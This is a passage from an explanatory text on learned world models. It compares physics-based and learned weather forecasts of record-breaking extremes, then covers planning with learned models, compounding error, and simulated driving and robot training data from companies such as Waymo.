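Cai and colleagues emphasise that models do much better when each video is judged by itself. Some of this gap arises because both videos in a pair must be good. Grok Imagine followed its prompt in 69.2 percent of single videos. If successes were independent, both videos would follow their prompts in 48 percent of pairs, close to its actual score of 49.2 percent. HunyuanVideo-1.5 shows the problem more clearly. Its motion looked physically sound in 64.4 percent of single videos, which would give about 41 percent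 for pairs, but it scored only 12.2 percent. In the 314 pairs where both videos passed every individual check, the final difference between them was wrong only 8.3 percent of the time, so most failures were already visible in at least one of the videos.

Results also varied with the kind of change. On average, models got the outcome right in 40.4 percent of pairs that differed in force or degree, such as gentle and hard acceleration, but in only 14.2 percent of pairs that differed in surface friction and 7.4 percent of those that differed in an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond to changes with obvious visual effects and neglect properties that a picture doesn't show, such as weight. Neglecting friction is a serious fault when predicting how a car will move, because a car needs a much longer distance to stop on ice.

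### Missing information and missing bias

Networks in these experiments failed for different reasons, and more data would help with some more than others. The moves of an Othello game fully determine the board, and the orbits contain enough information to work out how the sun's pull changes with distance. A network that doesn't learn these things has the information it needs, but its objective doesn't require learning them or its design makes them hard to find. In such cases, changing the design looks more promising than adding data of the same kind.

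Kang's out-of-range balls are a different problem, because the training videos don't determine how they behave. A generator needs an assumption such as inertia to predict their behaviour correctly, and nothing led these generators to favour that assumption over copying. The training data were more informative about new combinations, and greater variety removed most of the failures on them.

Another gap in video of people is that it shows only the actions they chose. People usually brake hard because something is in the way, so a generator prompted for hard braking on an empty road might add an obstacle. Passive video may be enough, or a system may have to act and see what follows. *World Models* considers this perhaps the most consequential open question. The two benchmarks can't settle it, because they compare finished models that differ in many ways.

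The Othello networks provide the best hint. Championship players avoid most legal moves because they are bad, so records of their games rarely show what happens after those moves. Random play includes moves regardless of merit, much as a randomised experiment assigns treatments at random. A detour is just another arbitrary move, which could explain why only the network trained on random games coped with detours. But that network also learned from about 178 times as many games (20 million versus about 112,000). The taxi network trained on random routes also still had a faulty map. Training an Othello network on only 112,000 random games would show how much of the difference came from the random moves.

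## Physics models against learned models when weather breaks records

Weather forecasting is the closest thing to a direct test of equations against data. Physics models compute future weather from the equations that govern the motion of air, while learned models are neural networks trained on a few decades of past weather. Both are world models, one written by hand and the other learned. They forecast the same quantities for the same places and times, so researchers can compare their accuracy. If equations can make up for missing data, physics models should forecast record-breaking weather more accurately than learned models.

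### How the two kinds of model work

A physics model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes. It computes how air, heat and moisture move between them over a few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the time of the forecast. The leading physics model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. ECMWF runs it once at high resolution to produce a forecast called HRES. Because small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly, ECMWF also runs the IFS ensemble, a set of 50 runs from slightly different starting conditions, and uses the share of runs in which an event occurs to estimate its probability.

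Physics models also contain parts fitted to data. Many clouds and most turbulence are smaller than a grid box, so meteorologists represent them with simplified formulas, called parametrisations, and tune the constants until the output agrees with observations. Forecasts of temperature near the ground depend heavily on these formulas.

A learned model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state six or twelve hours later, and uses that prediction as the next input. Developers mostly train these models on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. FourCastNet, one of the first, was trained on data from 1979 to 2015, or about 54,000 examples at four states a day. Once trained, these networks run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics model.

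ECMWF produces ERA5 by running a physics model over past decades and correcting the results with observations. The learned models compared here therefore depend partly on physical equations, which filled the gaps in their training data. Most learned models also start their forecasts from conditions that a physics model helped to estimate. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) concludes that AI "shifts, rather than removes" the need for physics models.

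### Training without strong cyclones

It is usually hard to tell whether a network's training data included anything like a given storm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) controlled this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing storms from FourCastNet's training data. They tested the model on 20 Category 5 tropical cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. They measured strength by sea-level air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a Category 3 storm has a pressure of roughly 988 hectopascals (hPa), and they counted storms below 970 hPa as Category 5.

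| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random 25% of the data, but no strong tropical cyclones | About the same |
| All data with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also 25% | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| The same, but only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic | Pressure fell well below 970 hPa for many storms in that ocean |

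The second row shows that the problem was which quarter of the data the researchers removed, not the smaller amount of data.

The failure showed in forecasts of Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day in 2023. Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts of the storm with each version, running five separately trained networks from 51 slightly different starting conditions. Nearly all the forecasts from the first two versions reached Category 5. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering to about Category 3. When the researchers started this version from storms already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it again forecast weakening, as if pulling them back towards the strengths in that data.

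The version trained without strong cyclones matched the others on standard scores for global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms. A scaling curve based on average error would therefore not have revealed the problem.

This version's training data contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics, in large mid-latitude storms. But those storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. As a result, winds rise markedly as pressure falls in the tropics, but a mid-latitude storm can combine low pressure with light winds. Learning the mid-latitude pattern therefore did not teach the network how a tropical cyclone strengthens.

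Cyclones in the Atlantic and the Pacific, by contrast, work in the same way, so a network could apply what it learned from one ocean to the other. One network's training data included strong tropical cyclones and Western Pacific weather, but no strong cyclones in the Western Pacific. This is a recombined case in which the parts hardly interact. The transfer was incomplete, since this network matched the one trained on the full data on only three of 13 storms there. About half of all the removed data involved the Western Pacific, so this network also had far fewer strong storms to learn from.

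Sun and colleagues also checked a basic physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds in a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV,$$

where $V$ is the wind speed around the centre, $r$ the distance from it, $Z$ the height of a surface of constant pressure, $g$ the strength of gravity and $f$ a term for the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of low pressure, and the right side is what balances it. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this law whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones. The full version therefore forecast strong storms fairly well without respecting a law that its training data obeyed. Sun and colleagues infer that forcing the law on the other version might not have helped it much.

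FourCastNet is an old model, and the researchers chose it partly because newer ones cost too much to retrain 25 times. They expect other models that learn the same way to fail too, but that remains a prediction. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It describes StormGen, a network that generates the rainfall of whole storms. Its developers withheld from training the 96 most extreme storm periods, judged by duration and peak intensity together, including Hurricane Harvey. Given only the initial rainfall of each withheld storm and an instruction to produce an extreme one, StormGen generated many storms in the excluded range. However, producing a possible extreme storm is easier than forecasting when a real one will strengthen, and the withheld storms may partly have been new combinations of durations and intensities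 that StormGen had already seen separately.

### Rain in Dubai

*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth. The storm's rainfall was about twice the highest for the region in the learned models' training data. Yet GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, forecast the storm accurately eight days ahead.

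Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) considered two explanations in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*: extrapolation, or learning about strong events from weaker ones, and translocation, or learning from similar events elsewhere. They found evidence of translocation and none of extrapolation. FuXi, another learned model, forecast too little rain, so having similar storms in the data did not guarantee success.

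Translocation greatly improves coverage. Suppose a certain kind of storm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring each year in each of 100 similar regions, independently. A 39-year record has a 96 percent chance of containing no such storm from a particular region, but only a 2 percent chance of containing none from any of them. A few decades of worldwide weather can therefore provide as many examples as several thousand years at one place, as long as storms in different regions work alike. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) notes that a "record-breaking" event with no precedent in one place may therefore have precedents elsewhere in the training data.

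### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied a very large sample of records rather than single storms. For each grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any value beyond these in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can account for many of the heat records, because it covers many cells and lasts for days.

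They compared HRES with GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei. Over all weather, the learned models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except Pangu-Weather on temperature. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length. The gap was widest in short forecasts and narrower beyond five days.

The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated both the heat and the cold. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record, whereas the error of HRES, a physics model, hardly changed on cold records. Zhongwei Zhang compared this to "an implicit ceiling" in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*. His co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics models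 "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### Why a good forecast can miss every record

All three learned models in that comparison produce a single number for each place and time, and their training rewards numbers close to the average of the possible outcomes. Let $Y$ be tomorrow's temperature, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ given everything known today. The expected squared error of a forecast $x$ is

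$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-Y)^2\big] = (x-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

which is smallest at $x=\mu$. If 40°C and 44°C are equally likely, the best forecast by this measure is 42°C. Its squared error is always 4, while a forecast of 44°C has a squared error of 0 or 16, for an average of 8. If the old record is 43°C, the network will never forecast a new one, even though it may have learned that the chance is one half.

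Anyone who then looks only at the days that reached 44°C will find that the network's forecast was 2 degrees too low on all of them. Selecting days by how far they exceeded the record makes the underestimate grow with that margin, even when the network forecasts the average perfectly. The pattern Zhang and colleagues found therefore does not by itself show that networks can't extrapolate.

The argument doesn't explain everything in their results, however. If HRES is a single draw from the same possible outcomes, 40°C or 44°C with equal chances, then on days that reach 44°C its squared error is 0 half the time and 16 the other half. That averages 8, compared with 4 for the network, which forecasts 42°C. In general, a single draw's expected squared error is larger than the average's by $\sigma^2$, whatever the outcome. A single run catches some records that the average never will, but it should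 still have the larger squared error, and HRES had the smaller one. Its lead was also widest at short forecast lengths, when the possible outcomes have had little time to spread apart and averaging should matter least.

HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. It may contain better information about records, or the networks may blur sharp peaks more than a true average would. The choice of reference data also matters. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5, and HRES against ECMWF's own high-resolution estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. When they also scored versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against ECMWF's estimate, HRES still did better.

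Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both ERA5 and the ECMWF estimate. For temperature records two days ahead, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest error when scored against the ECMWF estimate. The physics model's lead on record temperatures therefore depends on which reference is used. On wind records, HRES had the smallest error against both references, so that part of the original finding looks more reliable.

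### Forecasts that give probabilities

A fairer test compares learned ensembles with physics-based ones. Some newer networks learn to produce many possible outcomes instead of their average. In October 2026, two groups compared such networks with the IFS ensemble on the weather of 2022.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, both based on models from Google DeepMind, on record heat over land. One of their measures is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of a record and $o$ is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30 percent scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. The right-hand column below gives the share of actual records that were hotter than every run in the ensemble, across forecasts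 of half a day to five days.

| Ensemble | Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records above every run |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| IFS with a statistical correction | 14% better | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% better | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% better | 9–17% |

Twelve hours before London's record temperature on 19 July 2022, all 50 runs of the physics-based IFS still forecast too low a temperature, while the learned ensembles gave the actual temperature a substantial probability.

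The reference data again affected the result. In 2022 ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat and the ECMWF estimate 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the two learned ensembles were about level with the IFS, better on some measures and worse on others. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Against these, the learned ensembles again beat the IFS, by 7 to 19 percent on the Brier score for records. This is the best evidence for the learned ensembles, because neither network trained directly on the station data. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every run of the learned ensembles, while 62 to 63 percent were hotter than every run of the IFS.

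Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 among them, on heat, cold and wind. They also looked further beyond the old records, in steps scaled to how much the yearly extremes at each place normally vary. For a threshold $u$, an actual value $x$ and a forecast probability $F(z)$ that the value will be at most $z$, their main score for heat is

$$\int_u^\infty \big[F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{x\le z\}\big]^2\,dz,$$

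where $\mathbf{1}\{x\le z\}$ is 1 if $x$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. It penalises an ensemble both for giving too little probability to a record that falls and for giving too much to one that doesn't.

The learned ensembles beat the IFS by 18 to 34 percent on record heat two days ahead, when both were scored against ERA5. Their lead was 55 to 62 percent for heat two standard deviations beyond the old record. They were also ahead almost everywhere on cold. Results for wind were mixed. One small model was about 29 percent worse than the IFS, and two others fell slightly behind it on extreme records ten days ahead.

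The growing lead on heat doesn't show that a network can predict heat of a strength it has rarely met. Only 28 cases in the year went two standard deviations beyond the record, and some may belong to the same heatwave. On those 28, WeatherNext 2's error over the full range of outcomes was 18 percent larger than that of the IFS. WeatherNext 2 scored better overall because the IFS gave such extreme heat about eight times as much probability as its frequency justified, which worsened the IFS's score when such heat didn't occur. Avoiding these false alarms is part of good forecasting, but it is a different skill from predicting the extremes themselves. The thresholds also came from ERA5, whose temperatures differ systematically from those of the IFS, which may account for some of the difference between the two models' scores.

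In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) made 50 forecasts with each of three older networks, including GraphCast and FuXi, by adding small disturbances to the starting conditions. This narrowed the gap with the physics ensemble but didn't close it, and a network trained to produce probabilities did better. What a network is trained to predict therefore affects how well it handles extremes, independently of how much data it has.

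### Misses and false alarms

Zhang also co-authored *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which returns to single forecasts and examines how much the verdict depends on the measure. The table uses its results for 2022, pooled over forecasts of one to ten days. A miss is a record that the model failed to forecast, and a false alarm is a record that it forecast but that did not happen.

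| Model | Heat records missed | Heat forecasts that were false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |

HRES forecast heat records 1.5 times as often as they occurred, while Aurora, a learned model from Microsoft, forecast them 0.4 times as often. HRES generally had the lowest error on days when a record fell, but that measure ignores false alarms. On a second measure, which counts false alarms and can weigh them three times as heavily as misses, HRES did considerably worse than all three networks at longer forecast lengths. A third measure tests how informative each model's forecasts are about coming records after its systematic errors are corrected, and neither HRES nor the networks were consistently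 ahead on it.

Biegert and colleagues conclude that the models contain roughly the same information about records and differ mainly in how readily they forecast one. If so, a user could correct much of the difference afterwards. The right measure depends on how the forecast is used. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply should worry more about missed records, while one that would have to evacuate thousands of people must also consider false alarms.

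The broad claim that physics models forecast record heat better than learned models no longer holds. Learned ensembles did at least as well in 2022, although that is only one year, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble. The evidence on record cold points the same way but comes from one study. Which kind of model forecasts record wind better is unsettled. Wessel and colleagues say it remains open whether learned models can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record.

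### Local records and globally unseen weather

Most of these records fall within the range of values seen by a network trained on the whole world. A temperature of 40°C was unprecedented in London but is ordinary on a summer afternoon in Baghdad. Because the studies define records by calendar month, a record for March may be lower than a normal July temperature at the same place. Many learned models also scale each variable by its worldwide average and spread, so the network receives the same number for 40°C wherever it occurs. Record heat is therefore often a recombined case, with a familiar temperature in an unfamiliar place or season.

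Such a record still isn't easy to forecast, because a network can work out from its inputs which place it is forecasting for, and may learn that London never gets that hot. The ceilings that Zhang and colleagues describe are local. A network that forecasts above one can apply what it learned from other places, as GraphCast did in Dubai, but that doesn't show it can forecast weather more extreme than anything in its training data.

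The training run without strong cyclones is the clearest test of weather that a network had not seen anywhere, and the network failed. An older experiment supports the same conclusion. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) placed the storm behind California's 2017 Oroville Dam emergency in a warmer future climate. Compared with a physics model, two learned models lost almost all of the warming's effect within a day. The test could not have shown the physics model to be wrong, because the researchers treated its output as reality.

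So the studies that compare physics models with learned models mostly use cases with precedents elsewhere. The cyclone study used a case with no precedent, but it compared versions of a network with each other, not with a physics model. The advantage of physics models therefore has to be inferred. Deleting strong cyclones from the archive would not change the equations of motion, though it might change constants tuned on such storms. Like the braking formula, the equations are the same above the highest recorded value as below it.

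A physics model can be able to produce record-breaking weather and still fail to forecast it correctly. HRES missed nearly half the heat records in 2022. Wessel and colleagues improved the IFS ensemble with a simple statistical correction fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The share of records that exceeded every run in the ensemble fell from around 40 percent to between 9 and 16 percent, although the corrected ensemble forecast records somewhat too often. Two years of data were enough to fix much of the weakness because the equations already supplied the rest of the forecast.

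A learned model can also supply inputs to a physics model. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* reports that, for the July 2023 floods in northern China, a regional physics model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain three days ahead when a global physics model supplied the conditions at the edges of its region, and 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied them. Pangu-Weather predicted the large-scale flow, for which decades of data offer many precedents, while the regional model computed the extreme rain. For cyclones stronger than any on record, Sun and colleagues suggest simulating the storms with physics models and adding the simulations to a network's training data.

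## Can a learned world model supply the missing cases?

Adding simulated storms to a network's training data helps only if the simulator is right about storms that nobody has recorded. Weather forecasters can rely on equations for this, but nobody has equations for how a cyclist reacts to a horn or how a crumpled towel unfolds, so developers of cars and robots increasingly train the simulator on data too. A car or robot can use such a learned world model to plan, by predicting the result of each possible action. Developers can also use one to generate rare cases for training or testing another system. But a learned world model has its own training distribution, so it may only move the need for data covering rare cases from one network to another.

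### Planning in an unfamiliar maze

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared planning with model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a rule for choosing actions without predicting their results. Both methods learned only from recordings of a dot moving around a simulated floor plan.

Their planner, PLDM, consists of two networks. An encoder $h$ turns a picture $s$ into a list of numbers, and a predictor $f$ estimates how those numbers will change after an action, $\hat z_{t+1} = f(\hat z_t, a_t)$. Given a picture of the goal, $s_g$, the planner searches for the sequence of actions that minimises

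$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert h(s_g) - \hat z_t \rVert,$$

the total distance between the predicted states and the goal over the next $H$ steps. It takes the first action, looks again and repeats the search.

In one test, the dot had to go through a door to get from one room to another. It did so in about 35 percent of the ordinary recordings. Sobal and colleagues also made a data set of the same size, three million steps, in which the dot never went through the door.

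| Method | Success with good data | Success when no recording passes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP (model-free) | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL (model-free) | 96% | 26% |
| GCIQL (model-free) | 94% | 22% |
| CRL (model-free) | 89% | 15% |
| GCBC (imitation) | 86% | 8% |
| PLDM (planning) | 80% | 34% |

With good data, the planner came last. When the door was missing from the data, it did better than most methods, but HILP did far better. HILP has no model that predicts the results of actions. It learns to represent places so that the distance between two representations matches the number of steps between the places, and this was enough to join recordings from the two rooms. A suitable inductive bias can therefore fill a gap in the data without a world model.

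The planner had a much clearer advantage in new mazes. Sobal and colleagues trained every method on random movements in 5 to 40 mazes, then tested it on new layouts. All the methods could solve a single fixed maze, but only the planner reliably solved new ones, even with only five training mazes. This is probably because a wall stops the dot in the same way everywhere. The planner's model only has to get that local rule right, and the search then finds a route, whereas a model-free method has to produce the right turn for a whole unfamiliar layout.

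The planner could also perform a new task without retraining. When Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of its objective, it moved away from a pursuer instead of towards a goal. But planning took about 100 times as long as running a learned rule. The tests used toy worlds, and the new mazes were recombined cases, with familiar walls in new places. Nobody tested the planner in a maze where walls behaved differently.

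### Small errors and tempting ones

A plan depends on a chain of predictions, each of which starts from the one before. Suppose the model adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, and that an existing error grows by a factor of at most $L$ per step. The total error then satisfies $e_{t+1} \le L e_t + \varepsilon$, so after $T$ steps

$$e_T \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1},$$

or $T\varepsilon$ if $L = 1$. Take an error of 1 centimetre per step and 50 steps, which is about what a car needs to predict a stop from 120 km/h on a dry road at ten predictions per second. If earlier errors shrink by a tenth at each step, the total stays below 10 centimetres. If they neither shrink nor grow, it can reach 50 centimetres, and if they grow by a tenth, more than 11 metres.

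Researchers call this compounding error. It can be larger than the formula gives, because the error per step, $\varepsilon$, rises once the predicted states have drifted too far to resemble the model's training data. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 works, lists geometric drift over long sequences among the common faults of generative world models. Planning again after every step helps, because each new observation corrects the starting point, but the model must still predict far enough ahead to reveal a danger while there is time to avoid it.

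A planner also makes a model's errors matter more, because it favours plans that the model overrates. Suppose a model evaluates 900 plans that stay in familiar conditions, each worth 0, and 100 plans that lead into unfamiliar conditions, each worth −1. Its errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and their standard deviation is 0.1 for the familiar plans and 1 for the unfamiliar ones. On average, the highest-rated familiar plan then scores about 0.3 and the highest-rated unfamiliar plan about 1.5. The planner will usually pick an unfamiliar plan, even though all of them are worse than the familiar ones.

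This is model exploitation, and a more thorough search makes it worse. With 10,000 unfamiliar plans instead of 100, the best-looking one would score about 2.9 but still be worth −1. For a car, such a plan might be a fast route through standing water that the model treats as wet road. So poor coverage can steer the planner towards the cases that the data cover worst, as well as leaving it without guidance.

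Developers can lower a plan's score when separately trained models' predictions about it differ. This keeps the planner near familiar conditions, but it also rules out good plans that lead elsewhere. Developers can instead try some of the plans the model scores highly in the real world and add the results to the data. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues for this approach wherever real trials are expensive. Agents would practise mostly inside the world model and act in the real world only occasionally, and developers would use each real outcome to correct both the model and the agent. Developers could then use the planner's mistakes to find the missing cases. This is a much better way to collect data than waiting for those cases to turn up, but it still requires real trials, and a trial with a car may end in a crash.

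### Larger models and more video

Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained world models of 26 Atari video games on 100,000 recorded steps per game, or roughly two hours of play. The recordings had to be of the right kind. Random play never reaches the later stages of some games, and a model trained only on expert play typically collapses as soon as an agent strays from the expert's path. Kim therefore recorded an expert program that replaced its own choice with a random action with probability

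$$p = 1 - \tfrac{1}{5}\log_{10}(1+i)$$

at step $i$. Play was entirely random at first, 20 percent random by step 10,000 and almost entirely expert by the end. Only about 9 percent of all the actions were random, but they gave the model examples of what happens after a mistake.

Kim then trained agents entirely inside these models and tested them in the real games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the agents' median score was 0.77. The expert had needed hundreds of millions of steps in the real games, so the models replaced a great deal of practice. They did not replace exploration, because the recordings came from a program that could already reach the later stages.

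Kim also varied the size of the models, from about 6 million to 300 million adjustable values, while keeping the data fixed. Larger models predicted held-back recordings better in 12 games and worse in six. In another six, size made little difference beyond a certain point, and in the remaining two, larger models did worse until they were very large. When one model was trained on all 26 games together, making it larger no longer worsened its predictions in any game once it was large enough to fit its training data. Training on a variety of games seems to have protected the model against overfitting, although in each of the four games Kim compared, a model of the same size trained only on that game was more accurate.

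In three of the four games Kim checked, a model that predicted better also trained a better player. The link between prediction and performance was weaker in a robot-arm experiment that Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues reported in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026). They wanted to use ordinary internet video, which doesn't come with a record of actions, so one network compares successive frames and produces a short code for what changed between them. Another learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and that code. A small controller, trained on robot recordings, then translates the arm's real commands into these codes.

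With this translation, a world model trained only on internet video could plan how to move the arm to a chosen position. It did about as well as V-JEPA 2-AC, a similarly designed Meta model trained on recordings with known actions, but worse than the best planner based on Meta's V-JEPA 2. The comparison is close partly because Garrido and colleagues used V-JEPA 2's visual network to process the frames. Even so, the result suggests that a world model needs far fewer records of actions than its developers had assumed, which matters because such records are scarce.

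More video, a larger network and longer training all improved the model's predictions of natural scenes. On the robot arm, longer training clearly helped, but more video made no significant difference. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the arm's movements were too simple to show the benefit. Another possible reason is that the extra internet video mostly shows people walking into rooms or dancing, which is of little help in predicting an arm's movements. Neither Kim nor Garrido and colleagues tested conditions unlike those in the recordings, so their scaling results concern accuracy on fairly familiar cases.

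### Tornadoes and elephants on request

Simulated driving used to depend on what a company's own cars had recorded. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a generator built on Genie 3, a world model that Google DeepMind had trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Engineers can describe a scene in words, place other road users in it or change what the car does. They can also replay a real drive with a different decision, for instance to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way.

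The announcement includes a tornado, an elephant, a lorry facing the wrong way and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Waymo says that Genie's training lets it explore situations its fleet never observed. Genie still had to learn about those situations from data, which for the elephant was presumably other people's videos. Coverage now depends on what is in internet video rather than what Waymo has recorded, which is a real gain because the internet has far more footage of elephants.

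Other developers train a model to replace only part of the simulator. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a driving program sends its steering and braking to AlpaSim, a conventional hand-written simulator, which updates the positions of the car and everything around it. A learned model then draws what the car's cameras would show, and the driving program responds to the new picture. The learned model supplies only the appearance, which is the harder part to write by hand.

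World Labs applies a similar idea to robots in a process it calls real-to-sim-to-real (*Building Worlds That Train Robots*, 2026). Engineers record a real task, including the robot, its sensors, the objects and some demonstrations, and reconstruct it as an interactive simulation. They check the simulation by running the same sequence of movements in it and on the real robot and comparing the results, as they did with a two-armed robot packing a box. Then they vary the lighting, clutter, camera angle, physical properties and starting positions thousands of times, train the robot's control program on the variations and load it onto the real robot.

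### What generated cases can contain

There is an exact limit on what such data can add. Let $W$ stand for the facts about the world, $D$ for the data used to build the world model, and $A$ for everything else that went into it, such as the design of the network, any hand-written physics and the engineers' prompts. The generated data $G$ depend on the world only through $D$ and $A$, so

$$I(W; G \mid D, A) = 0,$$

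where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Anyone who already had $D$ and $A$, and unlimited time to work out what follows from them, would learn nothing more about the world from $G$. If a fleet's records fit two causal models of windscreen wipers and stopping distance, a million videos generated from those records can't show which is right.

Generated data can still help despite this limit. The network that learns from it usually had no access to $D$, so a driving program trained without any examples of elephants can learn about them from a world model whose training data included them. Working out the consequences of existing information is also valuable. A program given only the rules of Go can become superhuman by playing against itself, even though its games add no information to the rules.

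A simulator can also produce 10,000 versions of a one-in-a-million event on request. For events it simulates correctly, this removes the delay behind both the counting argument and Mobileye's argument about slow learning. A developer can also create new combinations, such as the school bus on a dark road with its stop arm out, without waiting for a camera to record one. But the generated scene will be right only if darkness and school buses affect each other as the model assumes. If that assumption is wrong, generating a thousand cases for every recorded one can just repeat the error.

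How accurate a simulated case must be depends on what the car should learn from it. To teach a car to stop before a flooded street, a simulator needs to show what the water looks like, and internet video contains plenty of floods. To teach it what depth is unsafe, or how its brakes respond after driving through water, the simulator needs physics that a picture doesn't show, and video generators model friction and mass poorly. Similarly, a simulated elephant that looks right is enough to teach a car to keep its distance, but not to predict what a frightened elephant will do.

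Values outside the range of all the data remain the hardest case. Wang and colleagues argue that generative world models reproduce patterns in their training data instead of solving the equations of motion. They also checked 163 papers that built such models and found only six in which a user could look up an object's state or a physical property during a simulation. A safety engineer can set a road's grip to 0.1 or read off the exact distance between a car and a pedestrian in an ordinary physics simulator, but in hardly any of these generative models.

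### Evidence from real use

Kim's agents trained inside a learned model and scored well in the real video games, which is direct evidence that such training can carry over. For robots, the claims are stronger than the independent evidence. World Labs says that control programs trained entirely in its simulations work on several kinds of real robot, and that simulated tests predict which programs will do better on the hardware and where they will fail. That would be an important result if it holds up, but it is a company's account of its own product. The phrase "zero real-world training data" may be true of the control program, but the simulation that trained it came from recordings of the real task, including demonstrations.

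Waymo does not report how much scenes from its world model have reduced failures on the road. It simulated a flooded street, and in the same year it issued a recall because its cars had driven into real ones. Waymo may not have trained on such scenes before those incidents, so the recall doesn't show that the training failed, but it does show that being able to simulate a case doesn't guarantee that the cars can handle it.

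### World models written as programs

A language model can also write a world model as a program. It gets a few recorded moves from a game, writes code that should reproduce them, runs the code and compares the result with what happened. It revises the code where the two differ.

A game on a board of 20 by 20 squares with four possible moves has 1,600 combinations of square and move. A learner that treated each combination separately would need to observe them all. A program could instead encode the rule that a move shifts the player one square unless a wall is in the way. One move in each direction and one collision would be enough to suggest that rule, which would then cover all 1,600 combinations. If the player later walks through a blue wall, the system has to add an exception for blue walls but can keep the rest of the program, much as engineers can replace a single equation in a causal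 model.

The five observations also fit countless other programs, including one with the exception for blue walls. The system chooses the simple program because it has learned how games usually work from an enormous amount of existing code and text, and this bias makes a handful of examples from the new game sufficient. The approach suits worlds with clear objects and exact rules. A street has to be turned into objects before a program can describe it, and no short program describes how pedestrians behave. A planner can exploit a missing line of code just as it exploits an error in a network.

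(Yang uses "code world model" for something else, a network that predicts what a piece of code would do without running it.)

### Waymo's crash record

In September, Waymo (2026) released crash figures up to the end of June, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares these with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same five areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In the injury comparison, it also corrects for unreported crashes.

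| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

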